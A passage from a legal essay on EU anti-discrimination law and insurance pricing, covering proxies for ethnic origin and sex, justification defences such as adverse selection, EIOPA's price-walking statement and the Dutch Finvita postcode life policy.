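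The lender had argued that the rules against money laundering required the extra check. The Court did not need to decide whether this was a good justification, because it found no difference in treatment based on ethnic origin. An insurer would be better off winning at this stage than relying on a justification, because it would not have to produce any claims data.

The outcome can be reconciled with *CHEZ*. In *CHEZ*, the company's choice of districts, its remarks about Roma people and its failure to produce evidence all pointed to ethnic origin, while Huskic's claim rested on his country of birth alone. But the Court could have recognised that birthplace does not determine ethnic origin and still asked whether the rule mostly affected minorities. Farkas, in training slides on EU anti-discrimination law, asks whether the judgment rejected too much.

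The Court has since qualified its position in a case about Danish public housing. Danish law requires a reduction in public family housing in certain deprived areas if more than half the residents are "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". Some tenants lost or stood to lose their leases as a result. The law counts the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and several other countries as Western and all others as non-Western.

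According to *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, neither nationality nor country of birth is enough to establish a person's ethnic origin, as in *Jyske Finans*. But a criterion that covers several ethnic origins can still be inseparably linked to ethnic origin, and the documents behind a law can help to show that link. Indirect discrimination also does not require the disadvantage to affect only one ethnic origin. A lender or insurer can therefore no longer safely argue that its rule is not ethnic discrimination because it burdens many different minorities.

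The judgment also suggests testing an insurer's pricing by comparing districts with the same claims costs but different ethnic populations. Atalay (2026) explains in *When Context Disappears* that Danish areas with similar social problems but fewer non-Western residents did not have to reduce their public housing. The Court regarded residents' greater risk of losing a home in the areas that did as a sign of less favourable treatment. Atalay criticises the Court for treating the stigma and the evictions as separate harms, when the stigma helped to justify the evictions.

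National courts can still reach different conclusions from the same facts. The Advocate General had found direct discrimination, according to The Brussels Times' *Forced integration of migrants in Denmark can be discrimination, European court rules* (2025). In November 2026 the Danish Supreme Court took the opposite view in a dispute over evictions from a housing estate in Helsingør, CBS News reported in *Top Denmark court upholds law allowing eviction of "non-Western" residents from "ghettos"* (2026). The court's notice, *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (Højesteret, 2026), states that the non-Western criterion was neither direct nor indirect ethnic discrimination.

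An insurer that used a group such as "born outside the West" would therefore run a real legal risk, though it would not be certain to lose. Using a single country of birth, with no other sign of an ethnic reason, remains closer to *Jyske Finans*.

### Nationality in Italian motor insurance

Italian motor insurers used nationality and birthplace openly, and the resulting disputes show why other rules matter when Directive 2000/43 does not apply. In 2011 the development organisation COSPE tested online quotes on behalf of ASGI, an association of immigration lawyers. According to Pietravalle, Garavello and Enwereuzor, *Relazione sul monitoraggio delle polizze RC auto*, the researchers selected 36 insurers and obtained usable quotes from 30. They entered the real details of two Italian women, aged 26 and 27, who had had no accidents in the previous five years. If an insurer asked for nationality,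 birthplace or the Italian tax code, which contains the place of birth, the researchers repeated the request with a French, Romanian, Bulgarian or Moroccan identity and kept the car and driving record the same.

Eight of the 30 insurers asked for at least some of this information, and six of those eight charged at least one foreign group more. All six charged the Moroccan customer more, five the Romanian and three the Bulgarian. The table shows six insurers' quotes from July 2011, rounded to the nearest euro.

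| Insurer | Information requested | Italian | Romanian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quixa | Citizenship | €548 | €851 | €1,100 |
| Zurich | Citizenship | €1,531 | €1,957 | €1,957 |
| San Paolo | Citizenship | €909 | €1,147 | €1,147 |
| Con Te | Birthplace | €905 | €1,100 | €1,159 |
| Linear | Birthplace | €706 | €831 | €831 |
| Genialloyd | Citizenship | €574 | €541 | €541 |

The amounts cannot be compared between insurers because the July tests used two cars in different provinces. Within each row, the quote for the Moroccan identity was 18 to 101 percent higher at five insurers and about 6 percent lower at Genialloyd. In September, Quixa's surcharge for the Moroccan customer had fallen to 50 percent and Zurich's had risen from 28 to 43 percent, though the choice of driver and car may explain part of these changes.

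The researchers attributed the differences to nationality or birthplace alone. Because they also changed the name, their method cannot rule out that the name had an effect. At Linear, however, the Bulgarian identity got the same quote as the Italian one, so a foreign name alone did not always raise the price.

ASGI and another group of lawyers, Avvocati per Niente, sued Zurich and Quixa in Milan. They relied on an Italian immigration statute that forbids imposing worse conditions on foreigners solely because they are foreign, and asked the court to order compensation for the surcharges. According to Cronache di ordinario razzismo, an Italian website that documents racism, Zurich had quoted an Italian driver €465, an Ecuadorian or Chinese driver €632, and a Romanian, Senegalese, Albanian or Cameroonian driver €665. Quixa's quote rose from €414 for an Italian to €625 for a Cameroonian.

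Zurich defended the factor by telling ASGI that proven statistics linked citizenship to a type of driving behaviour and therefore to a type of risk. In a letter to ASGI, the European Commission regarded the practice as a discriminatory restriction on the freedom to receive services. It said the restriction did not appear justified because citizenship has no effect on a person's ability to drive.

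These arguments address different points, because citizenship may predict claims without affecting driving ability, for instance if foreign drivers on average drive more or live in busier areas. But an insurer can ask about annual mileage and already knows the address. To defend a separate factor for citizenship, it would have to show that the difference in claims remains after accounting for such information. Zurich's quoted reply gives no figures, and Genialloyd's discount is a reason to doubt that every insurer's data showed the same pattern.

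Three insurers changed their pricing without a court judgment on the statistics. Cronache di ordinario razzismo reports that Zurich and Quixa changed their tariffs, and that Admiral stopped using nationality and settled a case that ASGI had brought in Rome. A case against Linear was still pending in Bologna at that point. In January 2012, the Italian insurance supervisor had told the national anti-discrimination office that 25 percent of the insurers it examined charged more because of nationality. The office recommended that all insurers stop, but a later academic audit of Italian quotes found price differences linked to birthplace.

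The lawyers could rely on the Italian statute and the EU's free movement rules, so they did not have to prove discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. Directive 2000/43 excludes nationality, and after the later *Jyske Finans* ruling, a claim based on birthplace would also have been difficult.

### Engine size, body size and occupation

Some factors have a clear connection with risk but also differ between men and women. In its guidelines on *Test-Achats*, the European Commission accepts factors that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". In its view, engine size meets this condition in motor insurance, but the driver's height or weight does not.

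Suppose men cost a motor insurer €600 a year and women €450, whatever their height. If 90 percent of tall drivers and 20 percent of short drivers are men, tall drivers cost €585 on average and short drivers €480. Tall drivers then cost 22 percent more, even though height has no effect among men alone or women alone. An insurer that priced by height would in effect be charging for sex.

Suppose a powerful engine raises the expected claims of both men and women by 25 percent. The effect remains when the insurer compares men only with men, or women only with women, so engine power predicts risk independently of sex. An insurer can therefore test a suspected proxy by checking whether it still predicts claims within each group.

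If men make up 80 percent of drivers with powerful engines and 40 percent of those with modest ones, the average costs are €712.50 and €510. An insurer that removes sex from its data and compares only these averages will set the engine factor at about 1.40 instead of 1.25. The extra 15 percentage points come from the larger share of men among drivers with powerful engines. The Commission's wording supports using engine size, but does not settle whether the insurer may charge this extra amount.

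Occupation raises the same problem more acutely. Some jobs involve long drives or night work, which may increase the risk of an accident. But many occupations employ mostly men or mostly women, so an insurer that may no longer price by sex can recover part of the lost information from occupation.

*Indirect Gender Discrimination and the 'Test-Achats Ruling'* (2015), by the economist Stephen McDonald, compares UK motor insurance quotes for male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations before and after the unisex rule took effect in December 2012. This design separates a general change in prices from a change in how insurers treat particular jobs. McDonald found that young drivers' quotes rose for male-dominated occupations relative to female-dominated ones.

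The timing suggests that occupation became a partial proxy for sex, because there is no obvious reason for the risks of particular jobs to have changed at the same time. Quotes alone cannot show whether insurers deliberately used occupation to identify young men or simply re-estimated their models without sex and so gave occupation more weight. If the reasoning in *CHEZ* also applies to sex, deliberate substitution would be direct discrimination. An unintended shift would more naturally count as indirect discrimination, which the insurer could try to justify with evidence that the occupation itself affects risk.

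### Can an algorithm discriminate directly?

A machine-learned model can combine hundreds of factors, so it may reproduce a protected characteristic even if nobody intended it to. Lawyers often treat this as indirect discrimination. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, 2023), which deals mainly with UK law, argues that some algorithms discriminate directly, so the company using them has no general defence of justification.

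Their argument also covers criteria that are inseparable from a protected characteristic. In the British case *James v Eastleigh*, a council gave free swimming to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords found direct sex discrimination, although the council had not wanted to favour women. A model can learn such a criterion without being given it. For example, an experimental recruitment tool at Amazon marked down graduates of two women's colleges. That rule would normally disadvantage only women, much as in *Dekker*.

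The other part concerns the reasons for a decision. A manager who unconsciously treats women worse can discriminate directly. Adams-Prassl and his co-authors argue that replacing the manager with a model that reproduces the same bias should not automatically turn this into indirect discrimination.

One objection is that few factors in an insurance model are inseparable from sex or ethnic origin. Postcode, occupation and type of car are imperfect proxies, and *Kalliri* shows that even a rule that excludes most women can still be indirect rather than direct discrimination. A model that combined many factors might identify a driver's sex correctly in, say, 95 percent of cases, but EU case law does not set a percentage at which a combination of neutral factors becomes "equivalent" to a protected characteristic.

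The argument about reasons also fits recruitment better than insurance. A recruitment model may learn from managers' past decisions, which can contain prejudice. A model of the risk premium usually learns from the cost of claims, so it may use a proxy for ethnic origin without copying anyone's prejudice. This weakens the analogy with the biased manager, but the analogy can still apply where human decisions affect the data, for example when staff investigate some customers' claims more thoroughly than others'.

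Weerts and colleagues point out that a finding of direct discrimination in EU law does not require moral wrongdoing. This counters the further objection that an algorithm has no reasons of its own. *CHEZ* also covers measures that a company either introduces or later keeps for ethnic reasons. An insurer may therefore have a good answer to a discrimination claim when it first discovers that a factor predicts insurance claims only because it reveals ethnic origin, but its position is much weaker if it then keeps the factor for that reason.

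## Which business needs count as a legitimate aim

If a neutral factor puts people of one sex or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, the insurer must justify using it, starting with a legitimate aim. The EU directives do not define that term. The Court of Justice has explained it mainly in disputes between employers and employees, and does not appear to have applied it to an insurance tariff. Which business needs count for insurers therefore depends on how far the reasoning in those cases applies to insurance pricing.

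### From *Bilka* to *WABE*

The Court set the standard in *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Weber von Hartz* (1986). A German department store excluded part-time employees from its occupational pension scheme, which affected far more women than men. The Court held that wanting to employ as few part-time workers as possible could justify the exclusion if this aim met "a real need on the part of the undertaking" and the exclusion was an appropriate and necessary means of achieving it. A commercial aim can therefore be legitimate under EU law, but the store had to show that the need existed.

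For a time the Court seemed to require less. In *Achbita* (2017), a company that supplied receptionists dismissed one of them for wearing an Islamic headscarf, which broke its ban on all visible political, philosophical and religious signs. The Court called the employer's wish to appear neutral to customers legitimate in principle and linked it to the freedom to conduct a business under Article 16 of the Charter. Hennette-Vauchez (2017), in *Equality and the Market*, warned that the ruling could weaken EU law on religious discrimination at work. *Freedom to Conduct a Business and EU Labour Law* objects more broadly to treating this freedom as a fundamental right, a reading it calls "fully unacceptable".

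In *IX v WABE eV and MH Müller Handels GmbH v MJ* (2021), the European Court of Justice made the test stricter. WABE, which ran day care centres in Germany, banned visible signs of belief among staff who dealt with children or parents. It suspended a carer who wore a headscarf, and had also made another employee remove a cross. The Court again accepted neutrality as a legitimate aim, but held that a "mere desire" to pursue it was not enough and that the employer must demonstrate a genuine need. Customers' legitimate wishes and evidence that the business would suffer without the rule can both help to show that need.

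The employer must also pursue its aim consistently. In the second of the two joined cases, a drugstore chain had banned only large, conspicuous signs. The Court held that small signs also undermine neutrality, so a partial ban was not suited to the aim.

The consistency requirement could matter a great deal to insurers. An insurer may argue that it must charge each district its expected cost, yet cap renewal increases or give discounts unrelated to risk. Such exceptions do not defeat the argument by themselves, but they suggest that the insurer can tolerate some gap between price and cost.

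### How far the employment cases apply to insurance

The case for applying them is strong, because the definitions in the equality directives barely differ and the Court applies its reasoning on one directive to others. In *WABE*, it relied on *CHEZ*, a case about electricity customers, when it held that judges must interpret "legitimate aim" strictly.

A court might be somewhat more lenient with insurers than the Court was with WABE, at least where the pricing disadvantages one sex. WABE's rule restricted freedom of religion, and the Court gave this as a reason to allow only what was strictly necessary. A higher premium does not restrict a comparable freedom. For ethnic origin, *CHEZ* requires a strict reading anyway.

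Insurers also have better evidence than other businesses for a need related to claims, because they can count the claims. A day care company, for example, can only estimate how parents would react to a headscarf. For needs unrelated to claims, an insurer's evidence is about as good as any other business's.

Customers' preferences are harder to rely on as a legitimate aim in insurance pricing. In *Feryn* (2008), a director of a Belgian door company said publicly that it would not recruit immigrants because customers did not want them in their homes. The Court treated this as direct discrimination. In *Bougnaoui* (2017), a company dismissed an engineer after a customer complained about her headscarf, and the Court held that the customer's wish was not a genuine occupational requirement. In *WABE*, the Court distinguished the customers' wishes in both cases from those of parents, who have a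 right to decide on their children's religious and philosophical education.

An insurer's low-cost customers may not want to pay for other people's claims. If they object to the expense, the insurer can try to prove that the expense is real and that these customers would leave because of it. An objection to the people themselves has no legal weight, so an insurer could not defend a surcharge on a mostly Roma district by showing that customers elsewhere would rather not share a risk pool with Roma.

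### Matching the price to the expected cost

Insurers most naturally argue that they need to charge each customer the cost of the risk. *Differentiatie of discriminatie van klanten van (financiële) ondernemingen* (van Praag and Slooff, 2020), an article on how financial firms treat different customers, describes a case in which the Dutch equality body accepted this argument. A life insurer charged a woman who had had cancer a higher premium because her medical treatment had increased her risk of dying early. The equality body saw this as indirect discrimination against people with a chronic illness, but considered it justified. If premiums did not follow risk, low-risk customers would pay too much and might leave, which would undermine the insurance system.

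This reasoning combines two arguments. The first, that customers should not have to subsidise each other, concerns fairness between customers. It is not obviously a need of the insurer, which earns the same either way, and the unisex rule shows that EU law sometimes requires such subsidies. The second argument, adverse selection, fits *WABE* much better because it describes a loss that the business itself would suffer.

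Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers who cost it €300 a year each and 1,000 who cost €500. Leaving aside expenses and profit, a common price of €400 covers its claims. Each low-cost customer pays €100 more than they cost, so the insurer loses €100 a year when one leaves.

| Share of the low-cost group that leaves | Customers left | Average cost | Loss at a price of €400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | €400 | €0 |
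| A quarter | 1,750 | €414 | €25,000 |
| Half | 1,500 | €433 | €50,000 |
| Three quarters | 1,250 | €460 | €75,000 |
| All | 1,000 | €500 | €100,000 |

If half of the low-cost customers leave, the insurer has to raise the price to about €433 to break even. The remaining low-cost customers then pay €133 more than they cost, so more of them may leave. In the worst case, this continues until only the high-cost customers are left, paying €500.

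But the process can also stop early. Many people will pay more than their expected claims because they prefer a certain premium to an uncertain loss. If everyone in the low-cost group thinks the cover is worth €450, none of them will leave at a premium of €400 unless another insurer charges less.

An insurer that relies on adverse selection therefore has to prove both that the groups differ in cost and that customers would leave. Its claims records can show that the groups cost €300 and €500, but it needs other evidence that customers would leave, such as competitors' prices or its own records of how customers reacted to past price changes. A factor that changes the premium by only €5 is unlikely to drive many people away, however accurate it is.

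### When cover is compulsory and the ban applies to everyone

The argument is much weaker if customers must buy the cover and no insurer may use the factor, because the 2,000 customers then cost the market €800,000 a year whichever companies insure them.

An individual insurer may still have an expensive mix of customers. Suppose insurer A has 700 low-cost and 300 high-cost customers, and insurer B has the reverse. A's average cost is €360 and B's is €440. Neither can charge the low-cost group less, so A's lower price attracts both groups. As high-cost customers also leave B for A, the two insurers' average costs should move closer together.

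Some adverse selection remains. Drivers who must have liability cover can still drop optional cover for damage to their own cars, or give up driving. Insurers can also try to attract the low-cost group through advertising or a lawful factor that correlates with the forbidden one. McDonald's quotes suggest that occupation became such a factor in the UK. An insurer that finds a good proxy can take low-cost customers from one that does not. Proxies therefore need close examination, but this competition is a weak argument for letting all insurers use the forbidden factor.

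A claim of indirect discrimination usually concerns one insurer, which may argue that its rivals would take its best customers if it alone had to give up a pricing factor. The insurer is then assuming that its rivals could lawfully keep using that factor. If a court finds a district factor unjustified, competitors that use the same factor with no better evidence should expect the same result. The insurer does face a real difficulty while enforcement proceeds one company at a time, but this should be addressed through action across the market and perhaps time to adapt.

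The Dutch insurers' association was looking for a solution of this kind for former patients. Van Praag and Slooff report that it wanted all insurers to commit to considering only recent medical history, so that no company would lose business by being more generous than the rest.

Such agreements have a limit in life insurance, where people who know that they are likely to die early can buy larger policies and healthy people can buy none. A common rule stops insurers from competing on the factor but leaves customers free to act on what they know. The adverse selection argument is therefore stronger for voluntary life cover than for compulsory motor liability cover.

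### What happened after the unisex rule

The unisex rule offers a test of these predictions, because insurers throughout the EU had to stop using sex as a rating factor on the same day in December 2012. If adverse selection were severe, customers of the sex that had paid lower premiums should have bought less cover where it was voluntary, and average premiums should have risen.

The early German study that Schanze cites found small savings for one sex and sharp increases for the other. This pattern can arise even if no customers leave. If 90 percent of an insurer's customers cost €500 each and 10 percent cost €300, the common price is €480. The majority saves €20 each and the minority pays €180 more each, while the insurer collects the same total as before. Insurers may also have added a safety margin because they did not know which mix of customers to expect.

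The German figures are also too early to show a gradual loss of customers. McDonald compared quotes, which show what insurers would charge, not how many people gave up their cover. Sass and Seifried derived their welfare losses from a theoretical model. None of this research establishes that the unisex rule made customers of the sex that was cheaper to insure leave the market. Since the insurer has the burden of proof, it cannot rely on the 2012 change alone to show that its own pool would unravel.

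### Staying solvent and avoiding costs

An insurer's need to stay solvent rarely explains why one group should pay more than another, because solvency requires only enough premium in total. In the adverse selection example, charging everyone €400 brings in the same €800,000 as charging the two groups €300 and €500. A price difference protects solvency only if the common price would drive customers away, so an insurer that relies on this aim usually has to prove adverse selection.

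An insurer may not justify unequal treatment by the cost of equal treatment alone. The leading authority is the European Court of Justice's *Hill (Social policy)* (1998). Kathleen Hill and Ann Stapleton had shared jobs in the Irish civil service, each working every other week. They moved up one step on the pay scale each year, but when they switched to full-time work, their employer counted two years of job-sharing as one. Hill dropped from the ninth step to the eighth. Of the clerical assistants who shared jobs, 99.2 percent were women.

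The employer argued that it had always credited only actual service and that this kept staff motivated. The Court dismissed the first argument as a general assertion without objective criteria and the second as irrelevant. It added that an employer cannot justify discrimination "solely on the ground" that avoiding it would cost more. An insurer makes similar arguments if it says only that its tariff follows normal market practice or that a new one would be expensive.

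The word "solely" is open to interpretation. Soakell (2021) reports that in *Heskett* the English Court of Appeal held that merely aiming to save money cannot justify indirect discrimination, but that a need to balance the books potentially can. According to the lawyer Connie Cliff, the dispute depended on whether an "absence of means" differs from cost. The judgment interprets EU case law, including *Hill*, but does not bind courts in the EU.

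The distinction makes sense but is easy to abuse, since almost any saving helps to balance the books. In a 2006 report cited by van Praag and Slooff, the Dutch equality body stated that financial considerations are not enough by themselves unless equal treatment would raise costs disproportionately. An insurer that loses €50,000 on a premium income of €800,000 could make a serious case, but an insurer that would only earn slightly less could not.

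### Keeping the purchase simple

An insurer may want to ask five questions on its website instead of 25, or use an address it already knows instead of checking how far someone drives. The commercial reason, according to Van Praag and Slooff, is that automated processes are cheap to run but expensive to build, so financial firms design them for the 90 percent of customers who are much alike, and the rest may not be worth a separate process.

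A Dutch insurer refused to cover caravans used as homes. It said that caravans did not present a higher risk but needed a different acceptance procedure, which did not suit its standard products sold online. The Dutch equality body accepted this reason and found the indirect discrimination justified, but urged the insurers' association to make sure that caravan dwellers could insure their belongings on normal terms.

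The insurer would probably lose today because the same business reason no longer counts. Dutch law treats caravan dwellers as an ethnic group, and the equality body has since decided that refusing to insure caravans is direct discrimination, because they cannot meet the insurer's condition without giving up their way of life.

Simplicity can be a legitimate aim for using a factor that remains neutral, and the Dutch body gave it some weight when it examined a life insurer's use of postcodes. However, it is a modest need, and its weight depends on how much it would cost the insurer to do without it. An extra question about annual mileage costs little, while a medical examination could cost more than a small life policy earns. In disability cases about access to banking, the Dutch body has required firms to explain exactly what effort and expense an adjustment would involve, and why they could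 not bear it given their size and budget. An insurer that relies on simplicity would be wise to provide the same details.

### Is profit a legitimate aim?

Price optimisation is the starkest example. Suppose a model identifies customers who are unlikely to switch and adds €70 to their premiums. If 60 percent of customers of one ethnic origin and 30 percent of everyone else receive the surcharge, the first group pays €42 extra on average and the others €21. Claims data cannot explain the €21 difference, because the insurer's reason for the surcharge is that these customers will pay it.

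In a similar case outside insurance, the American tutoring company Princeton Review set its prices by neighbourhood and charged more in areas where many people of Asian descent lived, apparently without intending to single them out. In *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) gives this example and considers whether profit can justify such price differences, but leaves aside risk-based insurance prices.

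There are good arguments that making a profit can count as a legitimate aim. It is lawful and central to a market economy. Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights covers freedom of contract, and therefore in principle the freedom to set prices. Scholars have concluded that courts rarely reject an aim as illegitimate. In *Bougnaoui*, the Advocate General accepted the interests of the employer's business as a legitimate aim and treated proportionality as the real test, according to *CJEU Case C-188/15 / Opinion*, a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA).

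Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, however, that the Court has never expressly accepted profit as a legitimate aim. It has accepted more specific aims, such as preventing fraud, protecting health or presenting a neutral image. In *Nikoloudi* (2005), it held that a member state cannot justify discrimination by budgetary considerations alone. The same may apply to a company that discriminates only to increase its profit, although one could reply that human rights law demands more of states.

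*WABE*, decided a year after Zuiderveen Borgesius's article appeared, strengthens the case against accepting profit as a legitimate aim. The undertaking must now demonstrate a genuine need. If lower earnings were enough to show one, the requirement would exclude almost nothing, because a company can say of any profitable practice that it would earn less without it. The Dutch equality body made the same point in its 2006 report, reasoning that many differences in treatment arise from business interests, so equal treatment law would lose much of its meaning if the pursuit of profit could justify them.

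An insurer that wants to defend a margin difference should therefore name a narrower aim than profit, such as recovering the cost of a sales channel or matching a competitor's discount. The defence will probably fail if the insurer's only reason is that some customers tolerate higher prices. Even a court that accepted profit as an aim would have to weigh the insurer's gain against the customers' loss, and here the insurer gains the same €70 that the customers lose.

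### How EIOPA treats prices unrelated to risk or cost

Insurance supervisors have reached a similar view of the worst cases on different legal grounds. In 2020 van Praag and Slooff found no rule in Dutch law against price discrimination as such, provided that it did not disadvantage a protected group. In its *Supervisory statement on differential pricing practices in non-life insurance lines of business* (2023), EIOPA told national supervisors how to apply insurers' existing duties under the Insurance Distribution Directive to such pricing. The directive requires insurers to treat customers honestly and fairly and to design products that suit the people they are meant for.

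The statement covers cases where customers with a similar risk and a similar cost of service pay different premiums for the same product. It leaves out price differences based on risk or cost. EIOPA is most concerned about "price walking", in which an insurer repeatedly raises a customer's premium at renewal for reasons unrelated to either. It gives three examples of unfair treatment:

- repeated increases because the customer is unlikely to shop around
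- repeated increases because the customer is not very sensitive to price
- a very low initial price, followed by sudden, significant and repeated increases

EIOPA considers that such practices do not meet the needs of any group of customers and so break the existing rules. It also warns that they are likely to be especially harmful to older people and people with little education or income, and that behavioural data unrelated to risk can correlate with protected characteristics.

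EIOPA's *Feedback Statement* (2023) answers objections that insurers' representatives and others raised during the consultation. Some argued that customers can protect themselves by shopping around. EIOPA replied that this is not enough, because some of these pricing practices work by charging more to people who are less able or less inclined to shop around. Another objection was that product rules are the wrong legal basis. EIOPA answered that it was not controlling prices, only asking supervisors to check whether pricing practices lead to unfair outcomes.

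The statement does not ban price optimisation altogether or create new legal obligations. EIOPA added the word "repeatedly" to its definition of price walking so that insurers could still use discounts to attract customers, which may also make cover more affordable for young, inexperienced drivers. Ireland went further in 2022, adopting regulations that, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, mainly address price walking in consumer home and motor insurance.

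EIOPA's statement is not discrimination law, so a breach of the duties it describes does not prove discrimination. But an insurer could hardly call its aim legitimate if it pursued that aim by treating customers unfairly under insurance law. Even a first-year discount that complies with the statement may go mostly to people outside a protected group, for example if the insurer offers it only through a website that few people in that group use. The insurer would then have to justify the discount. Attracting new customers is at least a more specific aim than profit, and the insurer can use sales records to check whether the discount achieves it.

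## Whether the means are appropriate and necessary: a Dutch life policy

An insurer with a legitimate aim must still show that its rating factor helps achieve that aim, that a less discriminatory alternative would not suffice, and that the harm to the disadvantaged group is proportionate to the insurer's interest.

The Dutch equality body, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens (the College), worked through these steps for a life policy whose premium depended partly on the customer's postcode. In its *Advies aan Dazure B.V.* (2014), the College found that the policy put people of non-Western origin at a disadvantage but was lawful. It published the premiums and life expectancies it relied on, so anyone can check its reasoning.

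### The neighbours' income as a rating factor

The policy, Finvita, was term life insurance, which pays a fixed sum if the customer dies before a set date. People often buy such insurance with a mortgage so that their family can keep the home. The product developer Dazure created Finvita with the comparison site Independer, which sold it online from 2012. Customers could usually take it out with a few clicks, without sending in documents.

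The premium depended on age, smoking, answers to a medical questionnaire and postcode, with a possible surcharge for a high body mass index. Because of *Test-Achats*, Dazure did not use sex. It used the postcode to estimate income, since people with higher incomes live longer on average. The Dutch statistics office publishes the average household income for about 440,000 postcode areas of roughly 40 residents each. Dazure sorted these areas into five income classes, from less than about €1,276 a month to €3,077 or more.

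The policy soon caused a political dispute, set out in *Vragen van het lid Merkies (SP) aan de minister van Financiën* (Merkies and Dijsselbloem, 2014). In December 2012 Merkies, a member of parliament, asked whether selecting customers by postcode was discrimination. Dijsselbloem, the finance minister, replied that no law prohibited postcode pricing as such, but that it might affect protected groups. Dazure then asked the College for advice.

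The table combines the College's main figures. The premiums are for a non-smoker aged 40 who buys €100,000 of cover for 25 years.

| Income class | Monthly premium | Years men aged 40 still live, on average | Years women aged 40 still live, on average | People of non-Western origin living in such areas | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | €19.40 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 2% | 1% |
| Lower middle | €17.67 | 39.6 | 44.8 | 24% | 10% |
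| Middle | €15.91 | 41.3 | 45.7 | 22% | 31% |
| Upper middle | €14.75 | 42.6 | 46.1 | 22% | 38% |
| Highest | €13.58 | 43.4 | 46.2 | 9% | 20% |

The life expectancies are from 2007 to 2010 and are for people grouped by their own household income, while the premiums depend on the average income of the area.

### How the College found a disadvantage

The College found no direct discrimination, because Dazure used the postcode to estimate income and life expectancy, and a postcode does not refer directly to a person's origin. It then compared where people lived and found that people of non-Western origin were more than twice as likely as others to live in lower-middle areas, and less than half as likely to live in the richest ones. They therefore paid a higher premium more often than others did, which was indirect discrimination unless Dazure could justify it.

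The statistics office used "non-Western" for people with roots in Turkey, Africa, Latin America and most of Asia. The objection from *Jyske Finans* that such a mixed group has no single ethnic origin has been much weaker since the judgment on Danish public housing.

The percentages for people of non-Western origin add up to only 79, so their average disadvantage is uncertain. If everyone bought the policy in the table, people of non-Western origin would pay between €15.45 and €16.67 on average, depending on where the missing 21 percent lived, and everyone else would pay €15.21. The average difference would be about 2 to 10 percent, far less than the difference between the poorest and richest areas.

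The College also considered whether charging people more because they are poor is itself discrimination. Dutch equality law does not protect people on the ground of income. Some human rights treaties forbid discrimination on the ground of property or wealth, but the College found that cases under them mostly concerned people who had lost their property or could not freely use it. It therefore assessed the policy only for discrimination based on origin.

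### Why a correlation was enough

Following the standard from *Bilka*, the College asked whether Dazure's aim met a real need and whether there was any discriminatory intent. Dazure wanted to offer the lowest possible premium "per postcode category", with as little paperwork as possible for the customer and the insurer, and the College accepted this aim in a single sentence.

That was too easy, because the wording makes postcode pricing part of the aim. If the aim is the lowest premium for each postcode category, pricing by postcode is almost certain to be suitable, and a single price for all areas cannot be an alternative. Dazure's aim could be described neutrally as selling cheap, simple life insurance at a premium that covered the risk. That would leave open whether it needed postcodes to do so.

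The College asked two experts, the actuary Vellekoop and the health economist Van Kippersluis, whether income was a suitable measure of risk. Both said that income predicts life expectancy well, but that researchers generally do not think a higher income makes people live longer. They explained that the link arises mainly because people in poor health often stop working early, lose income and die younger. Studies of people whose income suddenly rose had found no improvement in their health or lifespan.

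The College regarded this correlation as sufficient. This makes sense for an insurer, which needs to predict how many customers will die during the term, because a stable correlation can help it do so whatever the cause. According to the experts, income improved the prediction even when the insurer already knew a customer's age, sex, smoking habits and body mass index.

The cause still matters when deciding who should pay. If poor health lowers income, the extra risk lies mainly with people who are already ill, and Dazure asked every customer about their health. A healthy cleaner in a poor area might therefore pay for an illness she does not have, and which the questionnaire would have revealed if she did. The experts did not include the medical questionnaire in their list of factors, so their evidence does not show how much the postcode added to the prediction of risk once Dazure had the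 answers.

Both experts said that an area's average income predicts mortality less well than a person's own income, though they still considered it suitable. Vellekoop knew of only one study that had examined postcodes directly. That study, from the United States, found that postcode was still linked to mortality after accounting for income, age and disability.

The College then checked prices on Independer's website. For a 40-year-old non-smoker in Tuindorp, a prosperous part of Utrecht, Finvita was the cheapest option at €12.33 a month. In neighbouring Overvecht, where incomes are much lower, Finvita would have charged the same customer €16.00, and 15 other providers were cheaper, starting at €13.52. So Dazure achieved its aim of offering low premiums mainly to people in richer areas.

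The College did not object, because equality law lets a company focus on one part of the market. It cited a 2009 opinion about a bank that gave young professionals a discount at a shop selling only men's suits. A woman had complained that this was of little use to her, but the College's predecessor, the Commissie Gelijke Behandeling, held that a company need not offer something everyone can use equally. The comparison with Finvita is weak, because a customer in Overvecht paid more for the same cover, whereas the woman received a benefit she could hardly use.

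### Comparing the premium gap with the mortality gap

The largest premium difference was between the poorest areas, where customers paid €19.40, and the richest, where they paid €13.58. The premium in the poorest areas was therefore 43 percent higher. The College wrote that it was about 30 percent higher, but 30 percent is how much less customers in the richest areas paid.

The difference in the charge for risk was probably larger. Dazure also supplied its premiums for €25,000 of cover, which ranged from €6.61 in the lowest class to €5.15 in the highest. In all five classes, the premiums for €25,000 and €100,000 of cover fit a fixed charge of about €2.34 a month plus an amount proportional to the cover. Without that fixed charge, €100,000 of cover cost €17.06 a month in the poorest areas, 52 percent more than the €11.24 in the richest.

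To see whether the gap grew for larger policies, the College looked at Utrecht again. For €350,000 of cover, a 40-year-old paid €41.71 in Tuindorp and €56.02 in Overvecht, or 34 percent more. For 50- and 60-year-olds, the gap was about 36 percent. But the Overvecht price for the 40-year-old matches the price for the lower-middle class. By the same calculation, a 40-year-old in the lowest class would have paid about €62, 49 percent more than in Tuindorp.

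Dazure said that the risk of death differed more between the classes than the premiums did. The College noted that Dazure had not substantiated this, but still found the premium gap acceptable given the life expectancies. This is the weakest part of the advice, because the College could not judge the premium without knowing how many people died during the term. Finvita paid out only if the 40-year-old in the example died before 65, and even men in the lowest income class lived to about 76 on average.

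A rough calculation suggests that Dazure may have been right. In the Finnish formula from the *X* case, men's death rates rise by about 9 percent with each year of age. If Dutch death rates followed a similar pattern in every income class, a gap of 7.2 years in life expectancy would mean that men in the lowest class died at about twice the rate of men of the same age in the highest, and a surcharge of 52 percent would be modest by comparison.

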